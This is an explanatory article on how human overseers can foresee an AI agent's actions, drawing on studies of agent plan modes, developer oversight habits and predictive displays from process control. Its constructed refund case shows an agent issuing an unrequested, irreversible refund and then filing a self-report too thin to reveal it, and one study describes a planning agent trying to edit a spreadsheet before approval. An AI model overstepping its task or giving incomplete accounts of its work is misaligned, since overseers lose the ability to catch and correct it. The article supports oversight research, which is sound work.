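# Helping human overseers anticipate an AI agent's next actions

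## What an overseer can see before and after an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to do things like read files, run programs, send e-mails or move money. A user gives it a task, and the agent works through many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. Oversight means watching the agent and stepping in when needed. The overseer is usually a person, though some developers give part of the job to a second model.

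Overseers can stop or change an AI agent's action before it takes effect, or they can read the record once the agent has finished and repair what went wrong. To step in beforehand, they need some idea of what the agent will do. Anything that gives them that idea, such as a plan, a forecast or a display of expected results, is anticipation support. Reading the record afterwards is retrospective review. How much either can achieve depends on what the agent shows people and when.

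### The agent loop and its records

Agents run in a cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user types a request, a program around the model, called the harness, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this text to the model. The model then writes either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the values to use it with, such as a command and the folder to run it in. The harness runs any tool call, adds the result to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message instead of a tool call. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic describes the same loop for its own coding agent, Claude Code.

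The model acts on things like files and bank accounts only by writing requests that other software carries out. Every action is therefore briefly a pending action, one that has been proposed but has not yet run, and the harness can hold it in that state. A checkpoint is a point at which the agent waits while an overseer approves, changes or stops the next call. Without a checkpoint, the action usually runs before a person can respond.

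A run is one attempt at a task, from the request to the final message. It can leave four records: a plan, a series of pending actions, a log and a self-report. The plan, if there is one, comes first. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating its plan, so the plan can change midway. Some products have a plan mode in which the agent may change nothing until the user accepts a written plan. Pending actions appear one or a few at a time during the run. The log is an automatic record of the tool calls and their results, and it grows as the actions are carried out. The run ends with the self-report, which is the agent's own summary.

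In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The first entries are the model's reasoning, a command that prints the file, and the command's output. The reasoning entry contains a short readable summary and an encrypted block, so a person who opens it can read only the summary. The run ends with the message "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture," which doesn't show which commands ran. The text the model works from isn't a reliable record either, because Codex replaces a conversation that grows too long with a shorter, partly encrypted list of items. Anyone who wants to review the whole run has to keep the full log somewhere else.

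### A refund ticket, step by step

In this constructed example, a customer of an online shop writes that order 1042 arrived nine days late and asks for a refund. The shop's policy is to give a full refund, on request, for any delivery more than a week late. The customer has another late order, number 1017, and has never complained about it. The shop's support agent handles the ticket as follows.

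| Step | What the agent does | Can the shop reverse it? | What an overseer can know just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the refund policy | Nothing to reverse | The ticket, and the plan if the agent wrote one |
| 2 | Lists the customer's orders | Nothing to reverse | Also the policy, including the words "on request" |
| 3 | Refunds $60 for order 1042 | Only at high cost | Also that two orders were late; the amount and order number in the pending call |
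| 4 | Refunds $85 for order 1017 | Only at high cost | Also that the first refund went through; the amount and order number in the pending call |
| 5 | E-mails the customer about both refunds | No | Also that the second refund went through; the full text of the e-mail |
| 6 | Finishes with a self-report | Nothing to reverse | The complete log of tool calls |

Step 4 is a mistake because nobody asked for that refund. In its self-report, the agent wrote, "I refunded the customer for the late delivery and sent a confirmation." Both claims are true, and self-reports often give this little detail, so a supervisor who reads only them would close the ticket without noticing the mistake.

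An overseer could have caught the mistake at several points, but it gets harder to fix at each one. Once the order list comes back in step 2, the overseer can see two late orders, one complaint, and an agent with a refund tool. That is enough to anticipate the mistake, though nothing in the log is wrong yet. When the second refund is pending, the mistake is visible, but stopping it requires a checkpoint that holds the call and someone watching. After step 4, the log shows the error clearly, but the shop has to ask for its money back, and after step 5 the customer it has to ask also has a written promise.

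Lead time is the time between an overseer's first warning of an action and the action taking effect. Here a warning after step 2 comes one step before the pending refund. That isn't much for a run this short, but it would be enough time to send the agent a one-line correction.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 are irreversible, meaning that their effects are very hard or impossible to undo. Such actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified close to a million tool calls from the company's customers and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and a programmer can usually restore an edited file. In the refund run, three calls out of five are irreversible, so an average over all tool calls is a poor guide to the potential losses in a particular deployment.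 Claude also had to infer irreversibility from single calls, without seeing the rest of the run or knowing whether the action was real or part of a test.

### Foresight is more than seeing the pending action

An overseer who sees every pending action still lacks some useful foresight, and notation from *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps to show why. The paper models an agent as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step *t* the agent picks an action aₜ, given its internal state hₜ, its latest observation oₜ, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c.

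The model has already chosen the pending action, aₜ, so there is no choice left to predict. A forecast of the agent's behaviour is a guess at the actions that follow, aₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₂ and so on. These are harder to know because each depends on observations that don't exist yet, including the result of aₜ, and on an internal state that outsiders see only in part. A prediction of consequences is a guess at the effects of running aₜ. A disclosed plan is a statement of intended actions that the model wrote before most of the observations came in.

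Suppose the order list has just come back. The agent's plan might read "check the policy, find the order, refund it, e-mail the customer". Someone who has watched this agent before might forecast that it will refund every late order it finds. The consequence would be that the shop pays out $85 for an order outside the ticket. The pending action is only a refund call with an order number and an amount. An overseer who doesn't remember which order the customer complained about could read that call and approve it.

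These can also be right or wrong independently of each other. A plan may accurately state what the model was set to do at the time, but the agent may still do something else once it sees two late orders. A forecaster may correctly name the next call but misjudge its effect. Chen and colleagues give several reasons why it is hard to tell a call's effects from the call itself. A click that looks trivial may confirm a deletion. The permission the system exercises can differ from the action the model selected. Some relevant state becomes visible only after a call succeeds. Shell commands and calls to other programs are often easier to audit than clicks, but each one can have more authority over files and networks.

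Situation awareness, an older term from research on human operators, is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The usual definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) lists its three levels: perceiving the elements in the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future. The council adds that projection supports short-term planning and the weighing of options "when time permits". That condition matters a good deal for agents because they can finish a step in seconds.

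In the refund run, an overseer at the first level perceives a pending refund of $85 for order 1017. At the second level, the overseer understands that this is a second refund and that nobody requested it. At the third level, the overseer projects that the money will go out and that a confirmation e-mail will probably follow. A screen that shows pending actions directly helps the overseer with perception, but the overseer has to do the understanding and projection.

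Endsley's levels describe the overseer's understanding of a situation. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory used them to specify what a machine should display, in its Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. As *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* summarises the model, an agent should show its current actions and plans at level 1, its reasoning at level 2 and its projection of future outcomes at level 3. A coding agent that prints only a list of intended steps therefore gives the overseer level 1 information, without showing what those steps will cause.

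### How developers oversee agents in practice

How much overseers try to find out is a separate question from how much they could know. The most detailed account so far concerns software developers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Sixteen of them used agents for professional work several times a week or more. The researchers found four forms of oversight.

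Two of the four take place before the agent starts. In a priori control, as the researchers call it, developers set limits before any particular task. They choose how much the agent may do alone, list things it may never delete, and maintain a file of base instructions. Some developers spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. In co-planning, developers draft and revise a plan for a task with the agent, break the task into small pieces, and sometimes write the most important code themselves when the agent's plan keeps missing the point. Real-time monitoring means following the action log or the reasoning during the run, and pausing or stopping the agent. Post hoc review comes after the run, when developers read the changed code, run tests or ask another model to judge the result. For the shop, a cap of one refund per ticket would be a priori control, and agreeing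 beforehand to deal only with order 1042 would be co-planning.

Developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work after it finished. They rarely monitored agents live, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. Those who did mostly skimmed it. When they noticed trouble mid-run, it was often through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. Correcting the agent at that point didn't work well either. One developer found that a redirected agent would not get back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

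Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that task size explains much of this. Their participants mostly delegated small, well-bounded jobs when working on production software, and one said a typical run took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. An overseer learns little more from watching such a run than from reading the result. The explanation is plausible, but the study couldn't test it because it had no comparison group with longer tasks.

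Several developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent went on to do, and checked the plan instead of the work. One said that he looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. The plan is meant to help people anticipate the agent's actions, and using it to review finished work as well is safe only if agents keep to their plans.

The evidence is limited because 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 were describing their own habits. The interviewers also acknowledge that asking in turn about the time before, during and after a run shaped the division into four forms.

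Later evidence suggests that developers watch agents work more than the interviews indicated. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. In that survey, 57% reported that they watch an agent's output and intervene when needed, but only 20% reported logging or auditing what agents do. The low rate of logging is a problem for retrospective review because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the code.

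The 57% does not necessarily mean steady watching. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working on their own projects and found that they alternated between monitoring the agent and "waiting", when they did something else while it ran. Some supervised other agents, and one watched YouTube. Another described reading for a bit, leaving, and stopping the agent if something seemed really off at the next check.

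Usage data from Claude Code are consistent with intermittent attention. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The more experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns rather than 5% (a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A developer who checks in halfway through a turn that long has missed many steps and has to work out both what the agent has done and what it is about to do.

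## What predictive displays did for human operators

Pilots and chemical plant operators have long needed to anticipate problems because their controls take time to act. An operator who waits for a gauge to show a problem may be too late to prevent it. Engineers therefore developed predictive displays, which show the expected future state of a process beside its present state. Experiments since the 1960s have measured whether these displays make people better at intervening.

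### How the display works

The engineers Ziebolz and Paynter proposed the basic scheme in 1953, and Warner examined it for NASA in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems* (1969). A computer holds a model of the plant, which is the engineering term for the system under control, such as a spacecraft or a boiler. The model is a set of equations for how the plant responds to its controls. The computer copies the plant's present state into the model, then runs the model much faster than real time under some assumption about how the controls will move. It draws the result next to the present reading, as a path or a few points. Then it resets the model to the plant's new state and starts again.

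Warner distinguishes four kinds of display by what they assume about the controls:

- **On-line prediction** assumes that the operator leaves the controls as they are.
- **Off-line prediction** assumes a change, such as a lever returning to zero after a short delay.
- **Exploratory prediction** lets the operator try a setting on the model and apply it to the plant only if the predicted result looks good.
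- **Supervisory prediction** is for a plant that an automatic controller runs while a person monitors it. The computer models the controller as well as the plant.

With on-line prediction, an operator can find out what a control change would do only by making it. Warner cites a spacecraft rendezvous task in which people used 16% to 30% less fuel with off-line prediction, because they could test control changes without using fuel.

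### A tank, a valve and four design choices

Suppose a tank is 60% full, its level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute, and an alarm sounds at 80%. An on-line display extends the trend and predicts an alarm in 10 minutes.

Now suppose a valve is due to open in 4 minutes and will drain the tank faster than it fills. By then the level will have risen 8 points, so it peaks at 68% and the alarm never sounds. The two forecasts start from the same level and rate of rise, and differ only because the second includes a planned input. An operator who saw only the first would get a false alarm and might cut the inflow unnecessarily.

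The same tank shows how four design choices affect a forecast. One is the prediction horizon, or how far ahead the forecast reaches (Warner calls it the prediction span). A 3-minute horizon shows the tank at 66% and still rising, while a 10-minute horizon also shows the peak and the fall after it. Warner's rule of thumb is that the horizon should be roughly proportional to the system's response time. If it is too short, operators have to work out the rest in their heads, and if it is too long, they get information they don't need. In an earlier submarine simulation, people who could set the horizon themselves shortened it as the vehicle went faster.

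Model fidelity is how closely the model matches the plant. If the level is actually rising by 2.5 points a minute, the forecast is wrong by 2 points after 4 minutes and by 5 points after 10, so a poor model does more harm at a long horizon. Still, Warner describes two earlier experiments in which people did better with inaccurate predictions than with none, although in one of them the useful horizon shrank as the model got worse.

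Uncertainty about inputs is a separate problem. Suppose the operator knows only that the valve will open some time between 4 and 12 minutes from now. The peak could be anywhere from 68% to 84%, and the alarm sounds if the valve takes 10 minutes or more. A better model of the tank can't narrow that range because the uncertainty is about when the valve will open.

The update rate is how often the computer resets the model to the plant's actual state. If the valve opened at minute 4, an on-line display that updates every 3 minutes would keep predicting an alarm until minute 6. Frequent updates also make an inaccurate model less of a problem, because its errors have less time to build up.

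### When prediction helped

Warner tested the idea on a task much like docking a spacecraft. Participants had to bring a simulated object to a line on the screen and stop it there as fast as possible. The object kept drifting when they weren't pushing it, so they had to reverse the push at the right moment to stop it. They did this with no prediction, with on-line prediction and with exploratory prediction.

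With exploratory prediction, operators' timing was accurate whatever the object's speed or sensitivity, and on-line prediction worked nearly as well. Without prediction, the results varied more and generally got worse the further ahead operators had to think. The predictive displays made little difference when operators had to think only a moment ahead. Operators can already make short forecasts in their heads, so the displays help with longer ones.

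Prediction can also fail to help because a task is too hard. Rouse (1970), in *An Application of Predictor Displays to Air Traffic Control Problems*, had five people guide one simulated aircraft towards its landing path, 96 times each. In a harder version, three people merged three aircraft into a line, 160 times each. In most cases people learned faster with the predictive display, but its advantage shrank with practice. The display reduced errors but not the time people took, which the aircraft's dynamics limited. Forecasts that were too long slowed people down.

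The improvement was statistically significant only for the easier tasks. Rouse conjectured that a very hard task takes up so much of a person's capacity that they fall back on intuition and ignore the display. He had only a handful of participants, but several of them said that the harder tasks were taxing. If he is right, a forecast is least useful to an overseer who is already overloaded and might seem to need it most.

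### What a poor forecast costs

The most systematic of these experiments come from Loughborough University of Technology. *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (Goillau, 1978) describes five of them, which moved from laboratory simulations to a partly simulated reactor with real equipment.

| Task | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling steel ingots through heating pits | Students | With known arrival times, errors rose by 40% when the horizon shrank from a full screen to a quarter |
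| Scheduling jobs through a machine shop | Students | Use of the machines fell by 6% as the horizon shrank |
| Running a simulated chemical reactor | Students and research workers | People made less product with a rough predictor than with none |
| Keeping two meters within limits | Students | Time outside the limits fell by up to 40% with a rough predictor and up to 70% with a perfect one |
| Running a partly simulated chemical reactor | Experienced operators | Average profit per batch rose from £80 to £138 with temperature forecasts, and from £70 to £78 with acidity forecasts |

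The "perfect" predictor was a hypothetical one that used an exact model of the process. The rough predictor knew nothing about the process and only extended the recent readings. In its simplest form it used a straight line:

x(t + τ) ≈ x(t) + τ · x′(t)

Here x(t) is the current reading, x′(t) is its current rate of change, and τ is how far ahead the forecast reaches. By this formula, the tank's 10-minute forecast is 60 + 10 × 2 = 80.

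The formula depends on a good estimate of the rate of change, and small random jumps in a reading can spoil that estimate. This happened in the first reactor experiment because Goillau hadn't smoothed the readings enough, and people with the rough predictor made less product than people with no predictor. Even the perfect predictor didn't help when the reactor ran without disturbances, probably because people could manage the task without it. It gave the best average results once disturbances made the task harder.

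In the ingot experiment, people scheduled worse when Goillau made the arrival times somewhat uncertain. When he made them more uncertain still, people did better again, because they stopped using the display as he had intended. A moderately unreliable forecast may therefore be more dangerous than a very unreliable one, since people still act on it.

In the two-meter experiment, Goillau varied the speed of the plant, the uncertainty, the horizon and the quality of the model together. On slow plants, the rough predictor did about as well as the perfect one, although people had to adjust the controls more. Faster plants needed the better model. With the perfect predictor, the best horizon became shorter as the plant got faster and the uncertainty grew. Goillau thought earlier researchers had disagreed about the right horizon because they had studied different kinds of plant.

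The final experiment had the most realistic setting and the largest gain. Experienced operators at Warren Spring, a research laboratory, ran a reactor with real vessels and instruments while a computer simulated the chemical reaction. One pen on a moving chart drew the present temperature, and three others drew straight-line forecasts for 10, 20 and 30 seconds ahead. Average profit rose by 73%. A second group used the same pens to forecast acidity, which changes faster than temperature and which a straight line fits less well. Their gain was small and not statistically significant.

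Each group had only four operators, so the 73% is a weak guide to what another plant could expect. It is also hard to reconcile with the operators' opinions. They found the temperature pens "nice" but not much practical use, because they thought the temperature varied too little to need forecasting. Goillau suggested that they had used the forecasts without being aware of it. He also noted that the laboratory had already tried out several aids on them, and that they had become rather sceptical of help. He tested neither explanation. The mismatch is a reason for designers of such displays to measure what people do with a forecast as well as ask whether they like it.

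### Faster warnings and correct diagnoses

Keeping a reading within limits depends mostly on timing, but an overseer who notices a problem also has to work out what it is. This can be very hard in chemical plants, because a single fault can set off a flood of alarms. Before an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in under 11 minutes.

Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, tested a system called Early Warning that predicts which alarms are about to sound, and when. Participants watched 23 readings, eight with alarms, from a simulated refinery unit that separates lighter from heavier hydrocarbons. In each scenario one of six faults occurred, and participants had to pick the cause from a list as soon as they thought they knew it. A correct answer scored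 one point, and a wrong answer from the right part of the unit scored half. Some participants saw only the alarms that had already sounded, while others also saw the predicted ones.

People with Early Warning reached a diagnosis sooner, but their diagnoses were no more accurate. This may be because Early Warning gives people the same kind of information as ordinary alarms, only earlier. Two of the faults, a loss of hot oil and a fouled reboiler (the unit's heater), set off the same alarms in the same order, so forecasting the alarms could not help people tell them apart. Participants had to check the flow of hot oil, which drops to zero only when the hot oil is lost.

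In the same way, an early forecast of the shop's second refund would give a supervisor more time, but it wouldn't show that the refund was a mistake.

Researchers also need to ask whether a simpler display would work as well as a predictive one. Parush, Shtub and Shavit (*The Application of Project control Techniques to Process Control*, 2001) had people detect and handle faults in a simulated power plant. Some displays showed information about timing and past trends, and some added predictions. Time-based information significantly shortened response times both with and without prediction. Some of the benefit of a predictive display may therefore come from showing the process's history. An experiment that compares a forecast with a display of only current values can't separate the effects of history and prediction, and would tend to overstate the benefit of prediction.

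### Showing people what a robot expects to happen

The people in these experiments mostly controlled the system themselves. People who supervise robots have a role more like that of an AI agent's overseer, because software proposes or chooses the actions. Several experiments on supervising robots used the Army's three-level transparency model (plans, reasoning and projected outcomes).

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants sent unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Its recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. In separate blocks, participants saw the plans alone, the plans with the agent's reasoning,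 or the plans with the reasoning and a note of what remained uncertain. The figures below come from a review of such experiments, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), which gives the first row only as differences from the second.

| What the display showed | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | About 76% | About 55% |
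| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The last addition hardly changed how often people accepted good advice, but it made them much better at rejecting bad advice, which is the harder part of an overseer's job. It didn't raise workload or slow people down. However, this isn't clear evidence that showing projected outcomes helps, because the added text also described the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. People may have caught more mistakes because the text gave them a reason to doubt the plan, rather than because they could see its likely outcome.

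Two other experiments in Bhaskara's review tested projected outcomes separately from reasoning, and their results differed. Selkowitz and colleagues had people monitor a simulated robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. One version of the display added an icon for the predicted outcome of the robot's decisions, with one to three red blocks for the resources the robot was predicted to use. When the simulation paused for questions, people with this display scored higher than people who saw only the robot's reasoning, both on why it was acting as it did and on what would happen next. Also showing uncertainty did not raise scores further. Participants never had to correct the robot, so the experiment does not show whether better understanding led to better interventions.

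Wright and colleagues had people choose routes for a simulated squad with help from a software agent. When the display added a chart of how each route would affect the mission's remaining resources, people used more fuel than they did with the agent's reasoning alone, though their battery use didn't differ. Bhaskara concludes that the predictive information may have worsened performance, and that the studies as a whole don't establish how much information to show.

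*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger and more recent experiment, in which 131 students each completed 200 missions with a software adviser that was right 75% of the time. The fuller display showed both how the adviser had made its calculations and how conditions such as rain were projected to affect each plan. With it, people judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work easier. Because the reasoning and projections appeared together, the effect of the projections alone remains unknown.

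The paper also reports that in earlier experiments, fuller displays sometimes made people more inclined to agree with the software, whether or not it was right. In one experiment, people with fuller displays rejected less of its bad advice. This may be because a detailed account of a plan looks convincing even when the plan is wrong. The risk would be greater if the same agent produced both the plan and the projection, since one mistaken belief could distort both.

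*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) examined a wider set of 17 experiments. It found that transparency generally helped people who were responding to an agent's proposals or supervising it, without adding to their workload, though the results varied with the task and the display. Overall, the case for showing an agent's reasoning is stronger than the case for adding its projections.

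### What carries over to AI agents

Supervisory prediction is the closest of Warner's four kinds of display to the oversight of an AI agent. The agent is the automatic controller, and the plant is everything its tools can change, such as files, accounts and inboxes. A forecast needs a model of both. A world model, which predicts what state will follow a given action, could serve as the model of the plant. The controller is harder to model. An engineer can copy the rules of an ordinary automatic controller into the computer, but nobody has a short set of equations for what a language model will do next, and the agent may not have chosen its next action when the forecast is made.

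Extending a trend won't work well for predicting tool calls either. A straight line can forecast a temperature because the temperature in 10 seconds will be close to the temperature now, but tool calls don't change gradually. The refund agent's first two calls only read information, so extending the trend would have predicted another harmless call, but the next one paid out $60.

The findings about horizons are more useful. Goillau's best horizon became shorter as uncertainty grew, and an agent's run becomes more uncertain with every result that could change its course. A forecaster that predicts each next call correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get three calls in a row right about 73% of the time (0.9³) but ten in a row only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). An overseer may be better off with a reliable forecast of the next few calls than with a less reliable forecast of the whole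 run. The forecast would also need updating after each tool result, because that is when new information arrives.

Predictive displays are valuable in large part because a process such as a filling tank doesn't stop while the operator thinks. An AI agent can wait at a checkpoint for as long as the overseer needs. If a checkpoint holds every risky call, a few more seconds of warning are worth less than in a control room. With foresight, the overseer could still see that a harmless-looking call is leading towards a harmful one, or correct the agent's course before it has done a lot of work in the wrong direction.

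The participants in these experiments were also assigned to watch the display, whereas developers often check on a coding agent only occasionally. For someone who has just returned to a run, the power plant study's displays of past trends may be as relevant as its predictions.

The tank forecast improved most when it accounted for the valve's schedule. An agent's written plan can likewise show the overseer inputs that no trend would reveal. The comparison holds only as far as the agent follows its plan, as a valve on a timer follows its schedule.

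## Having the agent show its plan before it starts

Agents don't always write a plan by default, so developers have built plan modes that require one. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes such a plan as the agent's forecast of its own work. Once the user accepts the plan, it also becomes a record of what they allowed.

### From request to finished run

Plan modes differ in their details, but most follow the same steps. On the shop's refund ticket, they might go like this:

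1. The agent explores. It reads the refund policy and lists the customer's orders, but it can't issue refunds or send e-mails yet.
2. It asks questions. It has found two late orders and only one complaint, so it asks whether to refund both.
3. It writes a plan: refund $60 for order 1042, then e-mail the customer.
4. The supervisor reviews the plan and corrects it if necessary.
5. The supervisor accepts the plan, and the agent gets access to the refund and e-mail tools.
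6. The agent carries out the plan while a display marks each step as pending, in progress or done.

The agent looks up the orders before it writes the plan, so it has already found the second late order. A plan written before the lookup would have missed the order that led to the mistaken refund.

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source research system from Microsoft that follows much the same procedure for browsing the web, running code and handling files. They expected planning with the user to help in several ways. The user may notice that the agent has misunderstood a vague request, or may know something the agent doesn't. For example, an agent might plan to look for a laptop charger on Amazon when the user knows that only Microsoft sells the official one. People are also still better planners than agents in some domains. A user who has read the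 plan can also watch the run less closely, if the agent keeps to it.

On 162 tasks that required searching the web and reading files, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with help from a second model that played the user and had a human-written solution plan for each task. The simulated user commented on the agent's plans, but it also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the answer if the agent gave none, so we can't tell from this test how much of the gain came from planning.

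### Exploring and asking questions

During exploration, a coding agent might read related files, search for the code they depend on and run commands to trace how data moves through the program. Developers can tell the agent to change nothing at this stage, or take away the tools that make changes. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) describe building a plan mode for Microsoft Excel. They first gave a single agent instructions for both planning and acting, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while it was still planning, so they split the work between a planning agent with no editing tools and an acting agent that could read the plan but not rewrite it.

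Developers also have to decide what happens when a user doesn't answer a question. Claude Code and the code editor Cursor show multiple-choice cards and require an answer to every one. In the Excel prototype, users reply in the chat and can skip questions. If they skip one, the agent doesn't ask again, but makes an assumption and includes it in the plan. Requiring answers ensures that the user decides each point, though a user with no opinion may pick something arbitrarily. Skipping saves effort, but the user has to notice the assumption when reading the plan.

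### What to put in the plan

A short plan makes it easier for the user to decide whether to allow the work, but the agent that carries it out may need file names, commands and code. Kumar and colleagues wrote their plans for the user, with at most seven one-sentence steps and no low-level details.

A Magentic-UI plan is a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the specialised agent that will do it. For example, to collect recent papers in a table, a browsing agent searches for them and a coding agent then creates the file. The developers chose ordinary language for the plans because users find it easier to read than computer programs, which are more flexible. But several of the 12 people who tried the system found its plans wordy or thought single steps combined too many things.

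Felder and colleagues tried to serve both readers with Waypoint, an add-on for the code editor VS Code. It puts code-level details in expandable sections and keeps the scope, assumptions, main decisions and acceptance criteria in view. For each important decision, the plan gives the reason and the alternatives the agent rejected.

In a Waypoint plan, the agent labels each assumption by its support: evidence in the code, a claim from a named outside source, a check planned for later, or mere assertion. For an assertion, the agent must also state what will happen if it is wrong. The plan also lists sources the agent couldn't reach. In the refund example, the agent would label "the customer wants refunds for every late order" as an assertion and add that the shop might pay out $85 nobody had requested if it is wrong, and a supervisor could reject that line in seconds.

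This works only if the agent recognises its own assumptions. Waypoint has the agent reread the finished draft for premises it used but didn't state. Rereading should catch some of them, but it can't guarantee that the agent finds them all.

Acceptance criteria are yes-or-no conditions that the finished work has to meet. Where possible, Waypoint pairs each one with a command and its expected result, such as a test that should pass. It marks criteria that need human judgement, such as whether a page looks right, and the agent is not allowed to tick those off itself. The shop could check automatically that refunds on the ticket add up to $60, while a person would have to judge whether the e-mail was polite. The user can then check the finished work against these criteria instead of relying only on the agent's self-report.

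### Editing and accepting

Users can change a plan themselves or describe the change to the agent. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes changes to the whole plan from changes to a selected part, and small edits, such as deleting a step, from larger ones, such as merging several steps. A direct edit takes effect exactly as made. Sweeping changes are easier to describe than to make by hand, but the model may misread the request or alter parts the user wanted to keep. To limit that risk, the paper's prototype lets the user select part of a plan, has the model rewrite only that part, and fits the result back into the rest.

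Kumar and colleagues compared the plan modes of four coding tools in June 2026. All four limited the agent to reading during planning, asked clarifying questions, let the user switch modes and updated the status of steps during the run. They differed from each other and from the Excel prototype in other ways:

| | Claude Code | VS Code | Cursor | Cline | Excel prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
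| How users answer questions | Multiple choice | Chat | Multiple choice | Chat | Chat |
| Plan stays in view | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Users can edit steps in place | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Users can run part of the plan | No | No | No | No | Yes |

These products change quickly, and Felder and colleagues write that some tools do allow direct editing.

Users seem to value direct editing more than they use it. Only 2 of the 24 people who tried the Excel prototype edited a plan directly, though 14 praised the option. In a study of Waypoint, 16 developers left 56 comments and made two direct edits. Comments in Waypoint attach to a particular line, so the developer doesn't have to copy the passage into a chat to explain what is wrong with it. Being able to comment this way may matter more than being able to rewrite the text.

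A Magentic-UI user starts a run by pressing a button or typing "accept". Waypoint also requires users to accept the plan explicitly, but it doesn't make them click on each assumption, because its designers feared that people would get used to clicking without reading. But users who accept the plan also accept any assumptions they didn't scroll down to see.

Running only part of a plan gives the user another chance to review it. In the Excel prototype, someone making a household budget could run the first four steps, look at the sheet, and decide whether to continue. Six of the 24 participants used this feature. Partial runs suit spreadsheets because a half-finished sheet can show whether the work is on track, whereas a half-finished program may not run at all. In the refund example, the supervisor could let the agent issue the refund, then check the amount before the agent e-mails the customer.

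### Keeping the plan up to date during the run

Plans sometimes need to change after work starts, for instance because a website is down. In Magentic-UI, a lead agent regularly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If it needs a new plan, it asks the user for approval. Three of the 12 participants found this excessive when they had just requested the change themselves, and several wanted changes to the plan to be more visible.

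Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, deal with this by splitting the plan into a fixed part and an editable part. Plover is a system for agents that operate ordinary computer programs by clicking and typing. At time *t*, its plan is

Pₜ = (Cₜ, Uₜ)

where Cₜ is the list of completed steps and Uₜ is the list of pending ones. An update may rewrite Uₜ, but it has to leave the existing Cₜ unchanged. The user can therefore correct the next step without losing finished work, and can compare the old and new versions before approving the change. Users can type a correction, edit the pending steps or draw on a screenshot to show the agent where to click. Plover also proposes a new step itself if the agent keeps repeating an action and the screen stays the same.

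Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 benchmark tasks that another AI agent had failed. Plover completed 12 without help. One of the researchers then reran the other 26, stepping in where necessary, about twice per task. With this help, Plover completed 17 and got further than before on another 6.

The paper presents this as an upper bound, since an ordinary user wouldn't know the system as well or spot problems as quickly. None of the 26 tasks was rerun without help, so some might have gone better the second time anyway. Still, the result suggests that many failed runs need only a small correction, if someone notices the problem in time.

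### How plan review goes wrong

Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, most of them at large companies, about how they used plans. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or just approving them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then checked the resulting code line by line. Another read at most a page of a plan before accepting it.

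Five practitioners had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to check the result. This can be reasonable when the agent only edits files, but accepting a plan without understanding it offers no protection against an irreversible action. It can also waste time, even with ordinary code. One practitioner estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

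One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues received so many approval requests that they began answering "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" out of habit and stopped questioning what the agent proposed. An approval rate can't reveal this habit, because careful reviewers also approve most plans when the plans are good.

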